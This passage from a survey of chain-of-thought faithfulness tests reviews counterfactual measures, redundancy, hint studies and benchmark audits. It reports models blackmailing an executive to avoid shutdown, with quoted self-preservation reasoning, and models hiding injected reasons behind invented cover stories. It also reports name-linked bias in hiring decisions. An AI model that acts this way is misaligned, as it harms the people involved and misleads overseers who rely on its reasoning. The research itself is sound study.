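- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), P(*A*(*S*) = *y* and *A*(*S*′) ≠ *y*), is the chance that the model answers correctly with the intact chain and wrongly with the altered one.

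Sufficiency here describes the whole chain, while necessity describes a single step. Each definition compares two outcomes of the same run, but an experimenter who samples answers at random sees only one of them.

Yu and colleagues give two conditions under which PNS can be calculated from accuracy alone. One is monotonicity, which means that falsifying a step never turns a wrong answer into a right one. PNS is then the accuracy drop, P(*A*(*S*) = *y*) − P(*A*(*S*′) = *y*). The other is that the intact chain always produces the right answer. PNS is then 1 − P(*A*(*S*′) = *y*), so if the model is right 30% of the time with the falsified step, PNS is 0.70.

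Monotonicity often fails in practice. In the earlier example of ten video questions, gains and losses canceled out, so the calculated PNS would be zero even though two answers went from right to wrong. For tests of explanations, *y* should be the model's own original answer, because a reasoning step can cause a wrong answer as well as a right one.

Yu and colleagues used their measure to shorten chains of thought. In one setting, removing low-scoring steps cut the average solution to school mathematics problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. To estimate the scores, they used a second model that judged both the coherence and the answer of each altered chain, so the scores do not measure only how much the answer depends on a step. A low score also does not mean that the model ignored the step.

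### Two steps that each suffice

One problem in the paper is to calculate 99² + 99 + 1. Suppose a model solves it twice. In step A, it writes that 99² is 9,801 and that adding 100 gives 9,901. In step B, it writes that 99² + 99 is 99 × 100, or 9,900, and that adding 1 gives 9,901. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 9,901 in forced-answer mode.

| | Step B present | Step B removed |
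|---|---|---|
| Step A present | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step A removed | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Removing either step alone changes nothing, so testing one step at a time would give each a necessity of zero. But removing both lowers the probability by 0.90. Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score can detect such cases because it tests each step a second time with the earlier steps damaged.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss redundant causes in neural networks, and describes two forms of redundancy. In *overdetermination*, two causes both act, and either alone would be enough to produce the effect. In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect, and the other takes over only if the first fails. Neural networks contain such backups, including attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables others.

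The table would look the same under overdetermination and preemption. If the model says it used step B, that could be true under overdetermination, but under preemption step B might have been an unused backup. Removing step A to make step B matter shows that the model can use step B, not that it did so in the original run.

Redundancy is common in written reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removed single steps from the chains of four reasoning models and found that at most 8.9% of steps were critical to the answer. The paper concludes that more than 90% of steps can be removed individually, but this does not mean that they can all be removed at once. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looked for smaller sets of steps that still support the answer. Its measure of redundancy was 0.58 on easy problems and 0.34 on hard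 ones, and it fell from 0.46 to 0.32 when the prompt asked for concise reasoning.

The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of difficulty. For three of its four models, the first paper found a smaller share of critical steps on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks. It attributes this to harder problems producing longer chains, in which any one step matters less.

### When the answer stays the same

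An unchanged answer is compatible with at least four explanations:

- The model never used the structure.
- The model used it, but another source supplied the same information.
- The model reconstructed it, as language models can often do with shuffled words.
- The model noticed the damage and corrected it.

A further test can help to separate each pair.

| Possible explanations | Further test | Interpretation |
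|---|---|---|
| Unused or redundant | Remove the other sources of the information and repeat the original test | A changed answer suggests redundancy |
| Unused or reconstructed | Choose items whose original structure nobody could infer, or prevent the model from rewriting a missing step | A changed answer suggests that the model had been reconstructing it |
| Unused or corrected | Use a false step that the model could plausibly have written itself | A changed answer suggests that the model had been correcting the earlier version |
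| Redundant or reconstructed | Remove the other sources, but let the model keep reasoning | A changed answer suggests redundancy, and an unchanged one suggests reconstruction |
| Redundant or corrected | Falsify every copy of the information in the same way | A changed answer suggests redundancy, and an unchanged one suggests that the model checks against the question |
| Reconstructed or corrected | Compare subtle errors with glaring ones | Correction should be more common for glaring errors, while reconstruction should not depend on them |

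Models often rewrite a deleted step a few lines later, so deleting it once may not prevent reconstruction. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a chain of thought before a chosen sentence and had the model write the rest many times. If the sentence's content reappeared, they intervened again. They define a sentence's *resilience* as the number of interventions needed to keep its content from reappearing. To measure the sentence's effect, they used only runs in which nothing similar reappeared.

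The researchers applied this method to a scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI model, and the model finds emails revealing that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after about one to four interventions. Removing them hardly affected the final response, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Before the researchers accounted for reappearing content, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important.

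The method itself may produce part of the planning sentences' effect, because a run in which no blackmail plan ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail. This would not explain why the self-preservation statements have only a small effect. Those statements therefore look more like justifications than causes, although Macar and colleagues caution that a model could have a self-preservation motive even if its written statements had little influence.

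The same study shows how an unnatural edit can hide reliance. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns at influential points in the chains. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at those points had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, the handwritten sentences also left the next few lines of reasoning unaffected about twice as often as the model's own sentences did (24.5% of cases versus 11.4%).

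If a model corrects a false step, it must have processed the step, so its unchanged answer is not evidence that it ignored its reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) tested such recoveries with errors that the researchers had checked by hand to make sure each would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through. The paper calls a recovery faithful if the model's text identifies the error, and unfaithful if the model returns to the right answer without mentioning it. An unfaithful recovery is hard to interpret because a model that never used the step would produce the same text.

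Measuring the model's activations can help with such cases. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleting a step or replacing it with filler rarely had a meaningful effect on the answer, but it generally changed the activations at later steps more than paraphrasing the step did. The damage therefore affected the model's later processing, though this does not show that the original answer depended on the step.

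### When the answer changes

Suppose a video model says that a man entered after a door opened because the door moves first, and that its answer changes to "before" when the clip runs backwards. There are three possible explanations:

- The model relied on the order of the two events, as it said.
- It relied on something else that reversal changed, such as the direction in which the man walks.
- The reversed clip looked strange and disrupted its answers in general.

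A control edit that preserves the order of events tests for general disruption. A question with more than two options also tests for it, because a disrupted model should spread its answers across the options instead of giving the predicted one. Swapping the two events without reversing the motion within them separates the effect of their order from the effect of the man's direction.

Sometimes the answer depends on the stated reason, but something unstated led the model to that reason. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Some common sentences in its reasoning, such as those calling a candidate overqualified, made a rejection more likely. How often the model wrote sentences that helped or hurt a candidate's chances varied with the candidate's name.

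Comparing Black female names with White male ones, the researchers estimated that an average of 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision came through differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning. This figure comes from a statistical model, not an intervention. If it is roughly right, deleting "overqualified" from the reasoning could change the decision and seem to confirm the explanation, even though the candidate's name had made the model more likely to raise that objection.

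### Thought Injection

The text that influences a model's answer can also differ from the reason the model later gives. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* with a method called *Thought Injection*. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and identified one item in each that models almost always included, such as Einstein. They then inserted a reason for omitting that item into the model's private reasoning and let the model continue.

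The inserted reason for avoiding Einstein was either extreme, that he was human and the writer hated humans, or plausible, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it had not mentioned him. Each model answered each request 100 times per condition, for a total of 45,000 lists.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual item included, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
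| Usual item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Usual item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but on average the models disclosed the extreme reason in only 8% of cases and the plausible one in 40%. They often invented other reasons, such as that Einstein's main work came too early in the century. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 planned a cover story in its private reasoning and added that "the user must never know". A model's chain of thought can therefore affect its answer even when its later explanation of that answer is false.

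The design probably affected how often the models disclosed the reason. In the published examples, the instructions described the model's reasoning as private, and the inserted text presented leaving out the item as the model's own decision. When the researchers put the extreme text in the user's message instead, DeepSeek-R1 openly said that the user had asked it to leave out the item.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the follow-up question came after every response or only after those that left out the usual item. If it came after every response, the rates for DeepSeek-R1 are too low, because they include lists that still contained the item and so had nothing to disclose. Its rate for plausible reasons could then be as high as 63% among the changed lists (35.3/56.4), while its rate for extreme reasons would still be at most 7%.

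The inserted text was also a direct instruction to leave something out. The experiment shows that such text is often enough to change an answer, but it doesn't show that the steps a model normally writes have as much influence.

### Influences that the reasoning does not mention

Leaving out an influence is different from giving a false reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that many chains of thought that seem unfaithful are merely incomplete. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and studied chains that did not mention it. They separated two effects on the probability of B:

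- The direct effect is the change when the question contains the hint but the chain is one written without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when the question has no hint but the chain is one written under its influence.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chains therefore carried some of the hint's influence, apparently without mentioning it. However, the language model that checked the chains missed about two thirds of the mentions, so some chains may have mentioned the hint.

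Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 40 chains by hand. They copied progressively longer parts of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices in the chain. Damaging such a chain could change the answer and correctly show that the model relied on the chain, but it would not reveal the hint's influence.

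The first paper also found that, when given the professor's hint, Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts. This shows that the model can report the hint's influence, but it is weaker evidence about any one chain, because a model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its chains would reach about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

### How much one result should change an estimate

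Suppose an experimenter thinks a model is equally likely to rely on the order of events or not. The first test shuffles material whose order the model can often recover. The second test reverses the order of events, so that the correct answer flips. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Test | Answer unchanged if the model relies on order | Answer unchanged if it does not | Probability of no reliance after an unchanged answer |
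|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, order recoverable | 0.90 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Reversal, answer should flip | 0.20 | 0.95 | 83% |

With even starting odds, the last column is the second probability divided by the sum of the first two. For shuffling, this is 0.97/(0.97 + 0.90), or 52%. The experimenter learns almost nothing from this result, because the answer would probably have stayed the same either way. For reversal, it is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

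About 21 unchanged answers after shuffling would provide as much evidence as one unchanged answer after reversal. Even this estimate assumes that the results are independent and that the model relies on order for all the items or for none.

A changed answer is more informative in both tests. It raises the probability that the model relies on order to 77% after shuffling (0.10/0.13) and 94% after reversal (0.80/0.85). The probability also depends on the starting estimate. An experimenter who was initially 80% confident that the model relied on order would, after an unchanged answer to a reversed clip, be 54% confident that it did not.

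Harmless control edits can show how often answers change by accident, which helps to estimate how likely a changed answer is when the model does not rely on order. Estimating this for a model that does rely on order is harder, because it requires cases in which the experimenter already knows what the model relied on.

### Why pooled accuracy cannot settle one explanation

If falsifying a step lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points across 200 questions, the step might be decisive for 80 questions and irrelevant to the rest, or it might matter in some runs on every question. The overall figure does not show which case applies to the explanation a user has just read. In the Thought Injection study, Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons 71% of the time, but its rate for individual requests ranged from 16% to 99%.

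Repeating the test on a single question narrows the range of possible values for PNS but may not determine it exactly. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the tightest limits that data can place on quantities such as PNS without further assumptions. In the version in *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026), experimental results alone imply that PNS is at least the accuracy drop and at most the accuracy with the intact chain or the error rate with the altered one, whichever is smaller.

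Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 80% of runs with the intact chain and 50% with a falsified step. PNS is then between 30% and 50%. Dividing by 80% gives the probability that a particular correct answer needed the step, which is between 38% and 63%. If we assume monotonicity, the probability is 38%, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether that assumption is true.

An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by removing the randomness from the model's answers and comparing the two outcomes directly. This shows whether the answer changes on this question, but it doesn't rule out the alternative explanations for either result.

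Arcuschin and colleagues define unfaithfulness for a pair of opposite questions, not for a single explanation. When a model answers "no" to both questions, the contradiction does not show which of the two explanations is unfaithful. Whether a pair counts as unfaithful also depends partly on which responses are sampled. When the researchers collected many more responses from eight models, an average of 76% of the pairs they had flagged still met their criteria.

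## Checking the tests against explanations of known faithfulness

The experiments so far use tests to judge models and their explanations. To check the tests themselves, researchers need to see whether they score explanations known to be faithful higher than those known to be unfaithful. Without this check, nobody would notice if a test measured something else, such as the difficulty of the question.

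| Source of the known answer | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed cases | Edit a model, or train one on an artificial task, so that they know what decides its answer | The edit may fail, and constructed cases may differ from natural ones |
| Human labels | Have experts read a chain of thought and judge it | The experts see the text but not the computation |
| Internal measurements | Read or alter the network's activations | The measurement needs validating too |

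Human labels have the most serious weakness. An expert can see that a chain of thought skips a step or contradicts itself, but can't see whether it matches the computation that produced the answer. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### A score that followed accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) gave an early warning about these tests in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They examined a score that Lanham and colleagues had used to compare models of different sizes. The score is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A high share counted as unfaithful because the chain seemed to make no difference to the answer.

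Small models can get a high share of unchanged answers simply by always answering "A". Bentham and colleagues therefore divided this share by how often the model, answering without a chain, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. They tested three families of open models on eight multiple-choice tasks. Before the correction, the share had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025). Afterwards, the relation was strong (R² = 0.74), with more accurate models appearing less faithful. The researchers cautioned against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

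The correction probably creates part of that relation. Suppose two models each keep their answer on 90% of four-option questions. The first nearly always knows the right option, so after shuffling it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, and its corrected score is 0.90/0.25 = 3.6. The second mostly goes by the letter and picks the same one 90% of the time, so its corrected score is 1.0. The scores differ even though the chains made equally little difference to both models. The result is a good reason to distrust the corrected score, but it does not show that the original score only measured accuracy.

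### Giving a model a known reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) changed the facts a model works from to compare explanations of known faithfulness. They replaced the fact that Rihanna is a singer with the claim that she is a researcher in one copy of a model, and with the claim that she is a lawyer in another. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

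A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs for which it does:

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ **1**[*F*(faithful explanation) > *F*(unfaithful explanation)]

Here *F* is the metric's score on the same edited model, *n* is the number of pairs, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A metric that ranked the pairs at random would score 0.5.

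The researchers mostly made the edits by adding the new facts to the prompt, and they generated the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the edited fact. The table shows *D* for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. The first four metrics come from the tests by Lanham and colleagues, scored here by changes in the answer's probability. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation.

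| Metric | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
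| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No metric was significantly better than chance in all eight cases. Paraphrasing, which treats a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, was the most reliable. It always scored above 0.5, but significantly so in only five cases, and never exceeded 0.61. The filler-token metric ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so a researcher could not know in advance whether a higher score meant a more or less faithful explanation. Tests on larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement with size.

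The edits did not always work. A successful edit should make the model assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy results are therefore weak evidence about any metric, including CC-SHAP, which scored 0.94 on them.

The formula also counts ties as failures. When Zaman and Srivastava scored filler tokens by whether the answer changed, instead of by its probability, Qwen's fact-checking result fell from 0.82 to 0.008. A yes-or-no score will often be the same for both explanations, so the low figure does not mean that the metric ranked the unfaithful one higher 99% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are better at telling explanations apart. Continuous scores do give more information, but counting ties as failures exaggerates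 the difference.

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable metrics, and uses both to evaluate a method for training more faithful models. The preprint's figures in the table do not support this. The two metrics ranked first and second for Qwen on fact checking, but their averages across the eight cases are 0.49 and 0.46.

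According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) compared perturbation metrics with constructed cases and found AUROCs below chance. A metric with a below-chance AUROC tends to score unfaithful explanations as more faithful than faithful ones.

### What human labelers can see

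Editing a model gives researchers a known reason for its output, but it does not produce the mistakes that models make naturally. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected chains of thought that four models wrote for 378 questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains as faithful or unfaithful. They worked separately at first, then discussed doubtful cases, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they could not settle.

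The experts' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They applied the criteria in much the same way after discussion, but the criteria may still not identify unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so they used visible signs instead, such as skipping a step, reversing a conclusion without explanation, and discussing mainly the points that favor the chosen answer.

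Such a label can be uncertain. In one published example, a model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for "deep sleep" and correctly concluded that the word did not stand for anything. The experts marked this chain as unfaithful because, in their view, it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion seems to follow from the earlier steps, and the text doesn't show whether the model used them.

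Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods against the labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of unfaithful chains it finds with the share of chains it flags that are in fact unfaithful. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and subject, their best language-model judge scored 62, adding mistakes scored 45, removing steps scored 36 and random guessing scored 32.

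The judge had an advantage because it was given the same kind of evidence as the experts. The prompt Shen and colleagues publish for this task also defines unfaithfulness in nearly the same terms as the experts' instructions. A judge and the experts can therefore agree on which texts look suspicious without either identifying what produced the answers.

### The audit of the labels

In July 2026, Angdembay and colleagues audited the benchmark. They measured how well various signals separate the chains labeled unfaithful from the others, overall and separately for correct and wrong answers. Their main step-removal score is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is removed. A larger change is supposed to mean the chain is more faithful.

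| Signal | AUROC, all answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, in its intended direction | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Number of steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Language-model judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge's figures come from all 1,303 labeled chains, and the other figures come from 633 chains by two small open models. The comparison is still fair, because the judge scored 0.771 on the smaller set and using wrong answers alone gave 0.703 on the larger one.

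Step removal did clearly worse than chance in its intended direction. Knowing only that an answer was wrong worked much better, although a real monitor would not have the answer key. Only the judge clearly beat that baseline, and it did worse on wrong answers than on correct ones. No other signal was detectably better than chance on wrong answers.

Wrong answers were such a good clue because 233 of the 340 chains labeled unfaithful, or 69%, ended in one. Calling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong would correctly label those 69% and 71% of the faithful chains. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, or about 0.70.

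This figure depends on the version of the labels. In the original paper's counts, only 52% of the unfaithful chains accompany wrong answers, and the same calculation gives about 0.64. The experts also probably knew which answers were correct, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the concentration may reflect how people judge a chain once they know its answer is wrong.

### Why step removal pointed the wrong way

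Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can derive the answer again when a step is missing. Because of this redundancy, its answer hardly changes, and step removal scores the chain as unfaithful. If the model instead wrote a justification for an answer it could not derive, its answer depends on the text, so the same test scores the chain as faithful.

The average scores fit this explanation. For correct answers, removing a step changed the answer's probability by 0.23 on average when the chain was labeled faithful and by 0.41 when it was labeled unfaithful. For wrong answers, the changes were 0.37 and 0.40. The score is much lower for correct answers with faithful chains, where the model could probably solve the problem, than for the other three groups.

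The researchers also tested the explanation without human labels. They took problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". They kept the chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains for problems the model had solved unaided. Step removal again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B.

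This result is less independent than it looks. The unaided chains came from problems the model could solve, so the proposed explanation already predicts that removing a step would matter little. Some of the hinted chains are also unclear cases. Llama solved 59% of those problems when it tried them once more without a hint, so the hint may not have caused many of the changed answers.

The inversion (AUROC 0.349) shows that step removal disagrees with the human labels, but not which of them is wrong. Both could be right about different stages. A model may settle on an answer early, write a justification for it, and then use that text when it gives its final answer. The experts would object to how the model wrote the chain, while step removal would correctly detect that the final answer depended on it. Difficulty could also produce the disagreement, since harder problems may lead to both messier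 chains and less stable answers.

Whichever is right, a step-removal score cannot serve as ground truth for developing a new detector. Angdembay and colleagues describe a signal that correlated at 0.87 with the step-removal score but predicted the human labels no better than chance.

### Small models trained on arithmetic

A researcher who controls all of a model's training can define in advance what counts as following a step. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained three-layer transformers on short calculations modulo 97, which keep only the remainder after division by 97. In one example, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, the answer is 96 because −1 is equivalent to 96 modulo 97.

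The middle expression is the chain of thought. Suppose an experimenter changes its 18 to 40. A model that uses the step should answer 21, while one that skips it and works from the original problem should still answer 96. Both models would write the same correct text on unaltered problems, so no one could tell them apart by reading it.

The researchers put random numbers into some of the training examples. The models learned to follow the reasoning steps when few of the steps contained errors. Once the share of steps with errors passed a threshold, the models increasingly learned to skip the steps. That threshold depended on how many of the problems themselves contained errors. Even with no errors, the models learned to follow the step, although skipping it would have predicted the training data equally well. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since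 the step needs one operation and the original problem needs two.

One model also passed through a mixed stage between following the step and skipping it. When the problem and the step disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all possible answers. This would look like strong reliance on the step in a test that counted only changed answers, but not in one that checked for the specific answer 21.

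The experiment cannot independently validate falsification tests, because it already uses an intervention on the step to define faithful reasoning. The models are also tiny, and each chain has a single step. But the results show that ordinary training can produce either kind of model and prolonged training can turn one into the other.

### Copying internal states between runs

*Activation patching* copies internal states from one run of a model into another. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran models with and without a chain of thought. One layer at a time, they replaced the states at the chain's positions with states from the run without a chain, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the chain.

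Their *CoT Mediation Index* compares the two drops:

CMI = max(0, *D*(chain) − *D*(control)) / (*D*(chain) + *D*(control))

If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The index is set to zero when both drops are tiny.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, the index averaged 0.082 across the layers of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4, and zero for Qwen3-4B. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning matters more than size. However, a model can have a low index and still use its chain of thought, because attention can carry information from the chain to other positions in the early layers, after which changing the chain's own positions has no effect. The published table gives identical results for two unrelated models, Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, which suggests a copying error.

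*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features, to look for features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the direct answer, while removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect.

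The overlap in features between the two runs barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. When the overlap was above the median, the effect of removing those features was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So even inside the network, a resemblance between two runs is not evidence of causal influence. The removal experiment is also limited as a test of the chain, because the researchers compared the runs at the position of the answer and used only cases in which both gave the same answer. Some of the shared features may simply represent that answer.

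Angdembay and colleagues used internal measurements to compare constructed cases with the labeled ones. When they told seven models to justify a given answer, simple probes could distinguish the resulting chains from ordinary solutions in every model. In the two models they examined further, the same probes could not reliably pick out the chains experts had labeled unfaithful. Probes trained on the hinted chains did somewhat better in Llama, but only on wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62. A test that works on models told to rationalize may therefore fail on the rationalizations they produce unprompted. But errors in the human labels could also have weakened the match.

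### Words, patches and frames

None of these studies validates shuffling words, image patches or video frames as a test. The option shuffling method in FaithCoT-Bench only reorders the choices in a multiple-choice question. The proposed reason for the step-removal inversion suggests a similar risk for shuffling tests, since a model that can restore the original order may appear to have ignored the order.

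Some experiments in earlier sections include models with a known limitation. BagNets failed nearly all the visual anagrams, as expected, and a vision transformer without position encodings tolerated shuffled patches better than one with them. These results are evidence that the tests measure what a model can use, but they do not show whether the tests can distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations.

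Causal diagnosticity offers a way to check these tests. An experimenter could train one copy of a video model on clips in which only the order of two events determines the answer, and another on clips in which only a colored marker does. The experimenter would then give both copies a clip in which the two cues agree, paired with the explanation "the door opens first", which is faithful only for the first copy. Swapping the events while leaving the marker alone should change the first copy's answer but not the second's. The experimenter could then test whether shuffling all the frames also distinguishes the two copies.
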